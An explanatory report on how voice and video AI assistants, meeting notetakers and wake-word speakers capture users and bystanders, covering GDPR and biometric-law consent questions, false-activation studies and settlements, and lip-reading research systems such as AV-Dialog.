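# Voice and Face Capture by Conversational AI: Privacy and Consent in Video-Call Style Systems

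## What an AI in a video call captures, and who must agree

Conversational AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language, typed or spoken. Several now let users hold a spoken conversation with the microphone open throughout, and some also take live video from the user's camera, much like a video call. Google's Gemini Live accepts speech, camera video and a shared screen. OpenAI divides these functions between options called Live and Advanced. According to the company's help page, *ChatGPT Voice*, Live can take in speech while it is speaking, which engineers call full-duplex, but it has no video. Users can attach a still image to a Live conversation, but to share live video or their screen they have to switch to Advanced on a phone.

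AI notetakers, by contrast, record or transcribe a meeting between people and summarize it. They either join the call as a participant or capture the sound from a user's computer.

Assistants and notetakers run throughout a session, even when no one is addressing them, so they capture whoever is in range, including people who never chose the tool and may not know it is there. Whose agreement a company needs depends on what it does with the sound and pictures, and on whose voice or face is in them.

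### Ana and Ben

Ana, who lives in Lyon, props up her phone and starts a Gemini Live session with the camera on to get help with a leaking kitchen tap. Behind her, her partner Ben is calling a clinic on his own phone to confirm an appointment about his back. He is loud enough to be overheard, and he walks through the camera's view twice.

The phone's microphone and camera capture streams of sound and images, which the app sends to the provider's servers. *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, describes what typically happens to the speech next. Software turns it into text, then works out what the speaker wants and picks out details such as a tap or a leak. It looks up information if necessary, composes an answer and converts it into speech. ChatGPT's Standard option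 still works in that order. With Live and Advanced, OpenAI adds a transcript to the chat after the conversation and warns that it may not match what people said.

The assistants the EDPB describes wait for a wake word before transmitting anything, and wait for it again after each answer. Ana's session transmits continuously, so unless something on the phone filters out Ben's voice, his call to the clinic goes to the server along with her question about the tap. OpenAI warns that Live is mainly for one-on-one conversation and may respond when people are talking to one another, so Ben's call could also trigger a reply.

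After the AI replies, the provider may log the recording, a transcript or both. The provider may later give some of that material to human reviewers or use it to train its models.

### Live processing, retention and reuse

Ana's session can involve three separate acts. Live processing means analyzing the stream as it arrives, which the system must do to answer her. Retention means keeping the recording or transcript afterwards. Reuse means using either for another purpose, such as training a model or identifying a speaker.

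All of them count as "processing" under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016). Article 4(2) defines processing to include collection, storage, use and erasure. A company that analyses Ben's voice and discards it a second later has still processed it, so the law can apply even if the company stores nothing.

The large providers already separate these acts in their settings. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) ties retention to a switch called Keep activity, and training on sound and video to another. Under Meta's (2025) notice for the Quest headset, users can turn off storage of voice recordings and still use the assistant. Meta also counts any background sound during an interaction as part of the user's "voice conversation", which would include Ben.

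| Service | How long the company keeps recordings | Training on recordings | Training on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live (Google) | 18 months by default with Keep activity on; up to 72 hours with it off | Only if the user opts in | Yes, while Keep activity is on |
| ChatGPT Voice, Live and Advanced (OpenAI) | 30 days | Only if the user opts in | Possible if "Improve the model for everyone" is on |
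| Meta AI on Quest (Meta) | Up to one year if the user turns storage on; otherwise no longer than the processing takes | Only if the user turns storage on | Yes, by default |

In each of these services, the words are easier to reuse than the sound. That does little to protect Ben's privacy. The appointment is probably what he would mind a stranger learning, and it is in the transcript if the software caught his sentence.

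The periods in the table have exceptions. If human reviewers have looked at a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, even if Ana deletes her own copy. If she has Keep activity off but sends feedback about a bad answer, Google also collects her last 24 hours of chats, and reviewers may read them. If she later agrees to let Google train on her audio and video, that covers recordings already in her account as well as future ones, so the recording of Ben walking through the kitchen could become training material many months after the call.

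Agreeing to one act also does not legally count as agreeing to the others. The GDPR requires each use of personal data to have one of six legal bases, and Google relies on different ones for different uses. When Ana starts the call, she establishes only the basis for answering her questions, which is Google's contract with her. Google uses chats to improve its models on the basis of "legitimate interests", meaning that it has a good reason which the user's own interests do not outweigh. To train on her audio and Live recordings, it relies on her consent.

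The EDPB is stricter about reuse. A second EU law, the e-Privacy Directive, requires a company to get consent before reading information from someone's device, unless it strictly needs the information to provide a service the user asked for. That exception covers answering a question but not other purposes, and the Board concludes that consent will generally be the most suitable basis for what the company then does with the data. Google's reliance on legitimate interests for training on transcripts is hard to reconcile with this, although the guidelines are advisory and predate Gemini Live.

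### The account holder, the invited participant and the bystander

Ana is the account holder. She accepted the terms and can see the settings and delete the log. If Ana invited her sister to join the conversation, her sister would be an invited participant, who knows about the call but has no control over the account. Ben is a bystander because the system captures his image and voice, but he is neither its user nor an invited participant.

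People can move between these positions during a session. Suppose Ben finishes his call, leans over Ana's shoulder and asks what size washer the tap takes. He is now what the EDPB calls a non-registered user, someone who knowingly speaks to another person's assistant. The Board advises companies to use such a person's data only to carry out the request. Any other use would need consent, and the company has no way to link consent to a person it has not registered.

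Ben wasn't asking the assistant for anything while he talked to the clinic. The closest case in the guidelines is accidental activation, which the Board thinks is "highly unlikely" to count as valid consent. A company that discovers such a recording should check that it has a legal basis for each purpose, and delete the recording if it doesn't. The Board also recommends filtering out other people's voices wherever possible, so that only the user's is recorded.

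Google cannot rely on its contract with Ana to process Ben's voice, because that legal basis covers only people who are parties to the contract. In its notice, Google relies on legitimate interests for personal data that users supply about other people, and gives the example of an email from a named contact. That basis requires a balancing test, which takes into account what the person could reasonably expect. Google could fairly easily defend briefly analysing Ben's voice, since it arrived mixed with Ana's, but it would be much harder to defend keeping his conversation with a clinic for 18 months and training on the transcript.

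In practice, it is up to Ana to ask Ben. Google tells users to get permission before recording people in a Live chat, and OpenAI makes the choice about training an account setting. If Ana forgets to ask, she probably hasn't violated the GDPR, because it exempts what private individuals do in purely personal or household activities. Under Recital 18, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, that exemption does not cover the companies that provide the means for processing the data.

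### When the AI records a call between people

Ana's assistant is the other party to her call, so she knows it is there. On Monday she runs a notetaker on her laptop during a video meeting with a supplier. The notetaker transcribes their conversation but takes no part in it.

Whether people on a call can tell that they are being recorded depends on the product. *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) reports that some notetakers appear in the list of attendees, and that platforms such as Zoom and Google Meet tell users when a call is being recorded. Other software does not make the notetaker's presence clear, and a participant can record on a separate device without anything showing on screen. Thorin Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, advises asking everyone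 about recording before a sensitive meeting. Justin Daniels, an Atlanta corporate lawyer, will not discuss anything of substance until the notetaker is off, because he fears that clients could lose legal privilege if their words are shared with an outside company.

A notetaker exists to keep a record, so nobody can offer the supplier live processing alone. But it does not always keep more audio. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*, the company deletes the audio of a recorded meeting as soon as it has transcribed it, whereas it keeps clips from ChatGPT Voice for 30 days. The customer's administrator, not the supplier, decides how long to keep the meeting's transcript and summary.

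### Personal data and biometric data

Three kinds of law can apply to these recordings. Data-protection law, such as the GDPR, protects people against unjustified use of any information about them. Biometric-privacy law, such as the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), protects bodily measurements that can identify someone, such as voiceprints and face geometry. Wiretap law prohibits listening in on or recording a conversation without the required consent, which in some places must come from everyone taking part. A company can comply with one of these laws and break another. For example, the supplier's consent to recording a meeting does not cover computing a voiceprint from it.

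Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. Ben is identifiable even if the company does not know his name, as long as someone could work out who he is by means they are reasonably likely to use. That would be fairly easy with a recording of a man's voice in the kitchen of a named account holder. The recording of Ben is therefore personal data, and so is a transcript of what he said. White reported in October 2026, in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, that EU governments had agreed to keep the existing definition in negotiations over a reform of the GDPR.

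The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, describes biometric data as a type of personal information in *Key data protection concepts*, and the UK and EU definitions match. Under Article 4(14) of the GDPR, biometric data must result from "specific technical processing", relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allow or confirm that person's unique identification. Article 9 prohibits processing biometric data to uniquely identify someone unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

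An ordinary recording usually doesn't meet the first part of that definition. Under Recital 51 of the GDPR, for example, photographs become biometric data only when someone processes them by technical means that allow identification. Eurosmart's *EDPB Guidelines on "video surveillance"*, an industry association's summary of the Board's advice, says that footage of a person is likewise not biometric data until someone measures the person's characteristics.

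Ten seconds of Ben's voice can fall on either side of the line.

- A sound file of him talking is personal data.
- A transcript in which he mentions his back is also health data, which Article 9 protects whether or not anyone ever analyses his voice.
- A list of numbers computed from his speech, to separate it from Ana's, is disputed territory. Companies and plaintiffs in Illinois are arguing in court over whether such numbers amount to a voiceprint.
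- A comparison of his voice with a stored model, in order to establish that the speaker is Ben, is biometric processing of the kind Article 9 restricts.

The sound file is informally called "biometric-adjacent". It is not yet biometric data, but anyone who holds it can produce biometric data from it without needing anything more from Ben and without him noticing, so retention matters even if a company identifies nobody today.

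The EDPB's voice guidelines describe voice data as "inherently biometric personal data". Read literally, that would cover every voicemail, which is difficult to reconcile with a definition that requires specific technical processing. This matters less in practice than it seems to, because the Board applies Article 9 only where a company uses the voice to identify someone or where the data is sensitive for another reason.

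### What makes consent meaningful

Under the GDPR, consent is a freely given, specific and informed agreement that a person shows by a statement or other clear action. Silence does not count, nor does a box the company has ticked in advance. Ben keeps talking while Ana's phone is on the table, but Google cannot infer his wishes from that.

To agree, the man across the kitchen from Ana would have to know at least which company is responsible and what it wants the data for. As far as he can tell, she might be on a call to her mother. He would also have to be able to refuse without suffering for it, but his options are to hang up on the clinic or leave the room.

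Ana's position is better because she can refuse to let Google train on her audio and video and still use Gemini Live. But to stop training on her transcripts, she has to turn off Keep activity, which also cuts Gemini off from some connected apps, including Google Workspace. Regulators scrutinize consent when refusing it means losing features, but the rule does not directly apply here because Google does not rely on consent for transcripts.

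Consent must also be specific to a purpose. If Ben calls out "fine, film the tap", he has agreed to a video of the tap that might show part of his arm, but not to the use of that video to train a model. Where it makes sense to ask about different operations separately, the GDPR presumes that all-or-nothing consent is not freely given.

Finally, people must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. Withdrawal does not make the earlier use unlawful, and the company may keep the data it already has. When a user opts out, OpenAI stops training on new clips but may keep using older clips that it has already separated from the account. If a user switches off storage, Meta still keeps earlier recordings for up to a year unless the user deletes them.

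Ben has no account, so he cannot delete anything himself. He can write to the company and ask it to erase his voice, but under Article 11, if the company cannot tell which recordings are his, it does not have to collect extra information to find out. He would have to supply that information himself, such as the date and Ana's account name. Otherwise the company could find him only by comparing his voice with the recordings it holds, which would be biometric identification.

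## Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa: recording that starts with a wake word

Ana's Gemini Live session sends sound to a server for as long as it is open. Apple, Google and Amazon designed the older assistants Siri, Google Assistant and Alexa to send nothing until someone says a wake word, which is a set phrase such as "Hey Siri" or "Alexa". A smart speaker's microphone is on all day, but software on the device discards nearly everything it picks up.

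### From the buffer to the server

The device keeps the last moments of sound in a small memory buffer and continually overwrites them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Defendants' Motion to Dismiss the Third Consolidated Amended Complaint* (2021) summarizes allegations that Google Assistant works this way and that each snippet is lost unless the software detects "Hey Google" or "Okay Google".

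*Hey Siri*, a 2017 article by Apple's Siri team, explains how Siri detects its wake phrase. Software cuts the sound into slices of a hundredth of a second and feeds about twenty of them at a time to a small neural network. The network estimates how likely that fifth of a second is to contain each of about twenty kinds of sound, which are the ones that make up "Hey Siri", plus silence and other speech. A single match is weak evidence because the same sounds occur in many other words, so the software adds up the scores for the right sounds in the right order, allowing for how long people usually take over each. The total peaks just after someone finishes the phrase, and if it exceeds a set threshold, Siri activates.

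On an iPhone, the first detector is small enough to run all day on a low-power chip. When it detects a possible match, the main processor checks the same sound with a larger network and compares the voice with phrases the owner recorded during setup. In 2017, the sound then went to Apple's server, which could still cancel the activation if the speaker had said something similar, such as "Hey Seriously". In a later design for iOS 17, Apple moved the whole process onto recent devices and added a check of the full utterance to determine whether the speaker was talking to Siri.

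According to Amazon's current FAQ, *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, the audio an Echo speaker sends includes the fraction of a second before the wake word, and the speaker stops sending when Alexa determines that the interaction has ended.

### Why fewer missed activations mean more false ones

Someone mumbling "Hey Siri" from across a noisy kitchen may get a lower score than someone close to the phone saying "are you serious", which is one of Apple's own examples of a false trigger. When that happens, no threshold can accept the first and reject the second. If Apple lowers the threshold, Siri answers more mumbled requests but also wakes more often when nobody called it. Raising the threshold reduces both.

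Apple's engineers partly solved this by making the phone more sensitive for a few seconds after a score falls just short of the threshold, because people who get no answer tend to repeat themselves. Developers still have to decide how many false alarms to accept. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, allowed at most half a false alarm per hour of speech, then chose the threshold that missed the fewest wake words. In testing, their detector had 0.47 false alarms an hour and missed 4.5% of wake words. A compressed version had 0.26 false alarms an hour but missed 6.7%.

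A further filter after transcription can catch some mistakes, but it too blocks some genuine requests. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) tested one on exchanges that the existing system had misjudged. The filter stopped about 40% of the accidental activations and let through about 70% of the genuine requests.

### How often speakers wake by mistake

*When Speakers Are All Ears* (Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues, 2020) reports the first large controlled study of accidental activations. Researchers from Northeastern University in Boston and Imperial College London put seven smart speakers in a soundproofed cabinet and played them 134 hours of Netflix shows, containing just over a million words. The speakers ran Alexa, Google Assistant, Siri and Microsoft's Cortana. To detect activations, the researchers filmed the speakers' lights, examined network traffic and, for Amazon and Google, checked the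 recordings listed in the user's account. They excluded activations where the subtitles showed that a character had said the wake word. They played everything twice in each country, for a total of 536 hours.

In the American tests, the Cortana speaker woke by mistake 54 times, an Echo Dot set to the wake word "Echo" 53 times and Apple's HomePod 51 times. Dubois and colleagues calculated a rate of 0.40 false activations an hour for the first two, or one every two and a half hours of television. Echo Dots set to "Alexa" woke by mistake less often. "I'm sorry" woke the HomePod and "I care about" woke Alexa, but many of the triggers sounded nothing like a wake word. Most of the false activations recurred in fewer than a quarter of the runs, so a household could not simply learn which phrases to avoid.

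Half of the HomePod's false activations lasted at least four seconds, and a tenth lasted ten seconds or more. That is long enough for Ben to tell a clinic who he is and what is wrong with his back. For the Amazon and Google speakers, nearly every false activation the team filmed also appeared in the account's stored recordings. The team found no evidence that any speaker was recording constantly.

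These figures are from 2019 and 2020, and few homes have television-style dialogue running for hours beside the speaker. *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington in a lawsuit over Alexa, contains evidence from real homes. An Alexa device decides whether to wake about 2.4 million times a month and gets it wrong about once in a million, or two or three false activations a month. The plaintiffs' evidence suggested an average of one to three per device per month, and hundreds of millions in total since Alexa's launch. Amazon called them "exceedingly rare" internally but declined to describe them publicly as "very rare" because most customers would eventually experience one.

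### The contractors and the clips

To find and reduce false activations, a company usually has to examine recordings of people who never meant to be recorded. Apple's engineers wrote in 2017 that they estimated Siri's false-alarm rate every week by sampling from real use.

In 2019 the public learned that contractors were listening to such clips. The Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS reviewed more than a thousand Google Assistant recordings and found 153 conversations that the software had recorded by mistake. Dubois and colleagues cite reports that several companies had sent contractors recordings to transcribe, some of which contained intimate moments.

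Human review of recordings continues. Amazon says it covers "an extremely small sample" of interactions, and gives the example of a reviewer noticing that Alexa mistook a question about the weather in Austin for one about Boston. Meta alters the pitch of recordings from its Quest headset before reviewers hear them. This makes a voice harder to recognize, but reviewers still hear what the person said.

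### What Apple and Google paid

Both companies faced class actions in California from 2019. The plaintiffs in the Apple case alleged that Siri had recorded private conversations without consent and that Apple had disclosed them to third parties, who listened to and transcribed them, according to *Apple Agrees to Settle Siri User Privacy Claims For $95 Million* (2025), a notice from Lowey, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. They also alleged that advertisers received information from the conversations. Apple denied all the allegations, according to the settlement notice quoted in MacDailyNews' *How to claim your piece of Apple's $95 million payout* (2025).

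Apple nevertheless agreed to pay $95 million. According to *$95M Apple Siri Settlement, Approved by Court, Resolves Class Action Lawsuit*, the terms required Apple to pay each claimant up to $20 per device, for at most five devices, and to delete individual Siri recordings from before October 2019. iDrop News' *Apple's $95M Siri Settlement Payouts Are Arriving* puts the final payment at about $8.02 per device.

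Google agreed to pay $68 million to settle a privacy lawsuit over Google Assistant, and a judge gave final approval on October 13, 2026. According to Rijo (2026), in *Google's $68m Assistant privacy settlement wins final court approval*, the plaintiffs alleged that devices recorded when nobody had said the wake word or pressed a button, and that some of those recordings went to unauthorized contractors. They also accused Google of using accidental recordings to target advertising. Google denies wrongdoing. About 1.49 million people filed claims, and the lawyers will receive about $22.7 million plus costs.

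People who bought a Google device can expect roughly $18 to $56, while people in the privacy group, which includes household members whom Google Assistant recorded by mistake, can expect $2 to $10. The buyers get more because their case was stronger. Before the settlement, the judge had let them sue as a class for breach of contract and unfair competition over a product that didn't work as promised, but had refused to certify a class of users with accidental recordings.

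Neither settlement decided whether accidental recording is unlawful. Amazon fought its Alexa case instead, and in March 2026 the judge treated the plaintiffs differently depending on whether they had set up the device. Those who had registered a device lost their consumer-protection claims, mainly because Amazon had disclosed during registration that false activations could happen. The judge was willing to assume that Amazon had for a time been misleading about keeping and using those recordings. But these plaintiffs had no evidence that they had read the disclosures, so they could not show that they had lost anything because of them.

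People who lived with an Alexa device that someone else had registered did better. MLex's *Amazon fails to fully avoid US wiretapping case over Alexa recordings* (2026) reports that the judge rejected their wiretap claims over requests they had deliberately made to Alexa, because Amazon was a party to those exchanges, but let their claims over false activations continue. It remains to be decided whether the recordings from false activations were intentional and whether the plaintiffs should have known about them.

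### Amazon's 2025 change

Until March 28, 2025, some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process their requests itself. SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out* reports that the option worked on three models, only in the United States and only in English, and that Amazon said fewer than 0.03% of customers used it. Amazon withdrew the option mainly because Alexa's new generative AI features rely on Amazon's servers.

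Amazon moved these customers from an option that kept their audio in the house to "Don't save recordings", which only limits what Amazon keeps after processing the audio. Under its current rules, Amazon deletes the recording once Alexa has handled the request but keeps the transcript for 30 days. Anyone who chooses this setting also loses voice ID, which recognizes who is speaking.

The 0.03% figure is weak evidence that customers didn't care, since most of them never had the option. A small speaker could not run the models behind the new Alexa, but that doesn't explain why simple requests, such as setting a timer, could not have stayed on the device.

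### Is a wake word consent?

Saying a wake word has many of the features that the GDPR requires of consent. When Ana says "Alexa, what's the weather in Lyon?", she chooses the moment, addresses the system by name and states what she wants. A light shows that the device is sending sound, and she can refuse by not saying the wake word. Agreeing once doesn't commit her to later recordings, because each new request needs the wake word again. The American judge reasoned similarly that someone who speaks to Alexa on purpose has made Amazon a party to the exchange.

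At most, though, she has agreed to live processing, not to a contractor replaying her question.

Nobody has agreed to be recorded in a false activation. Meta's notice for the Quest headset nevertheless counts what people say after inadvertently activating Meta AI as part of their "voice conversations", and Meta keeps those recordings if the user has turned on storage. It deletes the ones it recognizes as false activations within 90 days of detecting them, and treats the rest like any other recording.

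Even when the wake word is genuine, a device can record other people in the room. If Ana asks a smart speaker to find a plumber while Ben is talking to the clinic, his words go to the server with her request. *A Speech-LLM Framework for Enrollment-Free Wake-Word-Guided Target-Speaker Recognition in Complex Noisy Scenarios* (2026) describes one remedy, in which the software uses the spoken wake word as a voice sample and follows only that speaker. The best version rejected other talkers about 92% of the time, but it also wrongly rejected 9% of genuine commands. Software that instead recognizes regular users needs a stored model of each person's voice. *Amazon Alexa Users Win Cert. Of 1.2M-Member BIPA Class* (Varona, 2025) reports on an Illinois class action over such models, called voiceprints, that Amazon allegedly made.

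The argument doesn't fit background sound either. Meta's "voice conversations" include background sound, so a child crying in the next room could become part of Ana's conversation. Some devices can also respond to sounds without a wake word. Amazon lets customers set certain Echo speakers to detect smoke alarms or breaking glass, and one person's choice then applies to everyone in the house.

### When no wake word marks each request

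Amazon is moving away from the wake word. When a customer joins Alexa+, the newer version of the assistant, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode on compatible Echo devices. Users can then make further requests without repeating the wake word, and on some devices they can interrupt Alexa's answer. Live sessions such as Ana's need no wake word for any request.

Accidental recordings are much harder to identify without a wake word. VRT NWS could count 153 of them because nobody had said the wake word. Ana opened her Live session on purpose, so nothing marks the recording of Ben's call to the clinic as an error, and a rule like Meta's 90-day deletion would not cover it.

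A live assistant also sends much more sound. One fifteen-minute conversation sends more than all 51 of the HomePod's false activations in 134 hours, which would have added up to less than nine minutes even if each had lasted ten seconds.

Other people also lose the warning that a wake word gives. Someone across the kitchen can hear "Hey Google," but Ana can start a session with a silent tap, and a person who comes in five minutes later won't have seen her do it.

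Software could restore some of the boundaries by judging which remarks are meant for the assistant. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) describes a detector that does this on the device, so the speech it rejects need not reach a server. But the right threshold varies with the setting, and accuracy fell sharply when the researchers removed the part that tracks context over time. The device would also have to analyze Ben's speech to decide whether he is talking to the assistant.

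Defenders of live sessions can argue that opening an app and tapping a button is more deliberate than saying a word that a television can imitate, and that everyone understands that a phone line stays open until someone hangs up. This is a good answer for Ana as long as she remembers that the session is running. If she turns away to argue with Ben about money, her consent rests on a tap she made ten minutes earlier for a different purpose. Ben didn't tap anything, and unlike the person at the other end of a phone call, he may not know that there is a call.

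## AV-Dialog: a research assistant that listens and watches lips

When Ana and Ben talk at the same time, Ana's assistant has to work out which voice to answer. People in a noisy room handle this partly by watching the speaker's mouth. *AV-Dialog* (Chen, Veluri and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that does the same. They built it at the University of Washington and Meta as a research system, not a product.

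### From a face to a stream of numbers

AV-Dialog processes video and sound in 40-millisecond chunks, or 25 a second. For each chunk, software called dlib finds the face in the camera image, and a neural network called AV-HuBERT turns the mouth area into lip features. AV-HuBERT learned from videos with matching sound, so it picks up the mouth movements that go with particular speech sounds. An audio codec turns the chunk's sound into 16 tokens. Each token is the number of an entry in a fixed list of sound patterns, and together they describe the sound closely enough to play it back.

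A version of Meta's Llama 3 language model takes in the tokens and lip features for each chunk, along with its own output from the previous chunk, and produces two streams. One is a transcript of the user's words, which runs about a second behind so that the model has enough context to recognize each word. The other handles turn-taking by signaling when the assistant should start speaking or put in a short "hmm" or "yeah". Most chunks need neither a word nor a signal, so the model outputs a blank for them.

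A second language model reads the transcript as it arrives. When the start signal comes, this model writes a reply and speech software reads it aloud. If the user starts talking again, the assistant stops and goes back to listening.

In an hour-long call, AV-Dialog would process 90,000 chunks, computing one set of lip features for each and 1.44 million audio tokens in total. These totals don't depend on how much Ana talks. Even if she spends 50 minutes silently reading the instructions for the tap, the system still has to process every chunk to detect whether she is speaking.

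Chen and colleagues also built a version in which a single model replies directly from the user's audio and lip movements, without writing a transcript. Eighteen people rated the helpfulness of the answers on a five-point scale, giving the version with a transcript 4.09 and the one without 3.02. An assistant that never transcribed its users would leave companies less data to reuse, but for now its answers would also be less helpful.

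### What the lips add

The main test used conversations that Meta recorded for a dataset, which Agrawal, Akinyemi and colleagues present in *Seamless Interaction* (2025). Chen and colleagues, who call the dataset InterAct, played the system one side of each conversation mixed with the voices of one to four other people from the same dataset. The power of the other voices ranged from about six times that of the user's voice in the hardest cases to about one-sixteenth in the easiest.

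Word error rate is the number of words a transcript gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the user said. The response ratio is the share of turns in which the assistant starts speaking between two seconds before and three seconds after the user finishes. About 90% of the turn changes between people in the recordings fall within that window. The ratio measures only timing, so an assistant can score well even if its replies make no sense.

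| What the system received | Word error rate, quiet | Word error rate, other voices | Response ratio, quiet | Response ratio, other voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 28.6% | 92.2% | 73.2% | 65.8% |
| Lips only | 67.8% | 67.8% | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Sound and lips | 16.3% | 30.8% | 74.5% | 78.8% |

The 92.2% figure may be too high. In a separate comparison of audio tokens, what appears to be the same sound-only version had an error rate of 63.4% with other people talking. Adding lips would then halve the error rate instead of cutting it by two-thirds, which is still a large improvement.

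On the project's web page, Chen and colleagues report that visual input improves turn-taking accuracy from 54% to 79% when other people are talking. The 54% is the accuracy of Moshi, an existing full-duplex speech model that has no visual input and also differs from AV-Dialog in other ways. Within AV-Dialog itself, seeing the speaker's lips accounts for 13 of the 25 points.

Lip video helps less in a quiet room. It still reduced transcription errors on Meta's recordings, but it improved the response ratio by only 1.3 points. On a second dataset of YouTube clips, it lowered the error rate in quiet conditions from 18.0% to 17.4%. The GDPR requires companies to limit the personal data they process to what they need for their purpose, so a company would find it hard to justify analyzing Ana's mouth 25 times a second while she is alone in a silent kitchen.

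### Reading speech from silent video

The system made about two errors for every three words spoken when it transcribed speech from lip movements alone. That is a poor transcript, but some of what a person says can still be recovered from silent video.

The lips-only error rate doesn't measure how well a machine can read lips in general. Chen and colleagues trained that version for comparison, and it had to transcribe the video as it arrived, which is harder than going through a whole recording first. The error rate also counts all words equally. A transcript of Ben's call that missed most of the small words but caught "back", "pain" and "Thursday" would score badly and still reveal what the call was about.

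In other respects, the figure probably makes the system look better than it is. The people recorded were indoors, in front of a 4K camera, and responding to set prompts. In the dataset that Agrawal and colleagues released, nearly all the test prompts also appear in the training data, so the model could learn what people tend to say in reply. On the YouTube clips, where lighting and head positions vary much more, the lips-only error rate was 87.1%. Chen and colleagues warn that poor light, a turned head or a hand over the mouth can all spoil lip features. The system probably couldn't read the lips of Ben, who walks past with a phone at his ear.

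### Tokens that keep the voice

AV-Dialog's most important design choice for privacy is its use of acoustic tokens, which preserve the character of a speaker's voice as well as what they say. Many earlier spoken assistants used semantic tokens, which represent what someone says and discard most of what distinguishes one speaker from another. If Ana and Ben both say "tap", their semantic tokens should be much the same.

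To compare acoustic and semantic tokens, Chen and colleagues trained a version of AV-Dialog on semantic tokens, with the same lip features and training method. With other people talking, its word error rate was 67%, against about 31% for the acoustic version, and its response ratio was 47.8%, against 78.8%. The system had almost the same error rate using lips alone, so sound without the speaker's identity seems to have added very little when several people were talking.

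AV-Dialog only has to tell the voices in the room apart. It doesn't need to identify Ana, and it has no stored voices to compare hers with. But the tokens it uses to separate the voices contain enough information for someone to recognize her or Ben. A codec can turn acoustic tokens back into sound, so a company that deleted its audio files but kept the tokens would still have a compressed recording. Under the GDPR, the tokens would probably have the same status as the sound file of Ben in the kitchen.

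Acoustic tokens may also help protect privacy. A system that can't tell Ben from Ana can't leave him out, so his call to the clinic is more likely to end up in her transcript. AV-Dialog comes close to the filtering the EDPB recommends, but it has to analyze Ben's voice to do so.

### AV-STE: repairing the words and passing on the voice

Chen and colleagues trained a dialogue model to take in video, which requires a lot of computing power and data. In *Noise Adaptive Streaming Audio-Visual Speech Token Enhancement*, Godiva, Kim and Ro (2026), at the South Korean university KAIST, instead left Moshi unchanged and built a separate module, AV-STE, that uses lip movements to clean up Moshi's input.

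Moshi takes in several streams of audio tokens at once, the first mainly semantic and the rest mainly acoustic. Noise corrupts the semantic stream, so AV-STE uses the noisy audio and video of the speaker's lips to predict what that stream would have been in a quiet room. It then gives Moshi the predicted stream instead of the corrupted one.

For each moment, AV-STE blends two estimates:

blend = λ × (original tokens) + (1 − λ) × (estimate from sound and lips)

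The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. It starts from how confident the tokenizer is, and the module learns during training how to adjust it. When one token is clearly more likely than the rest, λ is high and AV-STE relies mostly on the original, but when many tokens are similarly likely, λ falls and lip movements count for more.

When one to four other people were talking, AV-STE raised the average share of correct semantic tokens from 12.6% to 65.6%. Moshi's answers improved less. GPT-4o rated their relevance on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average rose from 1.42 to 1.91. In one example with heavy background noise, a speaker describes learning that a relative has terminal cancer. Without AV-STE, Moshi replied that it was a fan of the London Underground, while with AV-STE it replied, "That's not good."

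AV-STE repairs the semantic stream, which mostly discards the speaker's identity, but it passes the acoustic streams to Moshi unchanged, so the dialogue model still receives both Ana's and Ben's voices. A more private version could in principle repair the semantic tokens on the phone and send only those, but Godiva and colleagues did not test Moshi without the acoustic streams.

They did compare AV-STE with PASE, which cleans up speech without a camera. Against background noise such as music, PASE did slightly better, with an average relevance score of 2.11 to AV-STE's 2.02. When the noise was other people's voices, AV-STE scored higher, 1.91 to 1.67. PASE needs the whole utterance before it starts, so it can't be used in a live full-duplex conversation. Still, the comparison suggests that a camera helps most when other people are talking, which is also when there are bystanders whose privacy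 needs protecting.

### Does either system need the video itself?

Neither system needs to keep video to answer. For each chunk, AV-Dialog looks two frames (80 milliseconds) ahead and AV-STE looks four frames (160 milliseconds) ahead. Once the software has computed the lip features, it can discard the pictures.

The provider's server doesn't need the full picture either. AV-STE works from a 96-by-96-pixel greyscale image of the mouth, while the original frames from Seamless Interaction have 225 times as many pixels. If Ana's phone cropped the picture to her mouth before sending it, the server wouldn't receive images of her kitchen, or of Ben unless the software mistook his face for hers. The phone could instead send only lip features, which in AV-STE's version of AV-HuBERT are 1,024 numbers per frame, but that would be harder because it would have to run a large neural network throughout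 the call.

Lip features would be personal data, not anonymous data, because they would arrive from Ana's account and contain part of what she said. Neither team tested whether the features themselves could identify her.

A company might still want to keep the video to improve its product, even though the product can run without storing it. Lip features from one version of AV-HuBERT are of limited use for training a better one, but engineers can reprocess the original video repeatedly.

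The live assistants available today may not receive enough video to read lips. In *VideoFDB*, Mazumdar, Park and colleagues (2026) tested seven models that accept speech and video, including Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's Realtime models. They sent most of the models one frame a second, compared with 25 for AV-Dialog. None of the seven scored higher overall with video than without it.

Mazumdar and colleagues partly blame the low frame rate, since a nod or a glance can be over within a second or two. That gives developers a reason to capture more frames. But when the researchers raised the rate for the one model that allowed it, performance peaked at two frames a second, and the model's speech became increasingly incoherent at higher rates.

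### The people in the training data

AV-Dialog learned to match lips with speech partly from *VoxCeleb2* (2018), the dataset of YouTube clips, which contains over a million utterances by more than 6,000 celebrities, along with tracks of their faces. *VoxCeleb* (2017) explains how researchers collected the first version. For each celebrity, software searched YouTube for the name plus "interview" and downloaded the top 50 videos. It looked for the faces of people who were speaking, then used face recognition to check which of them belonged to the celebrity. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) describes the same combination of face tracking, face verification and speaker detection for the whole series.

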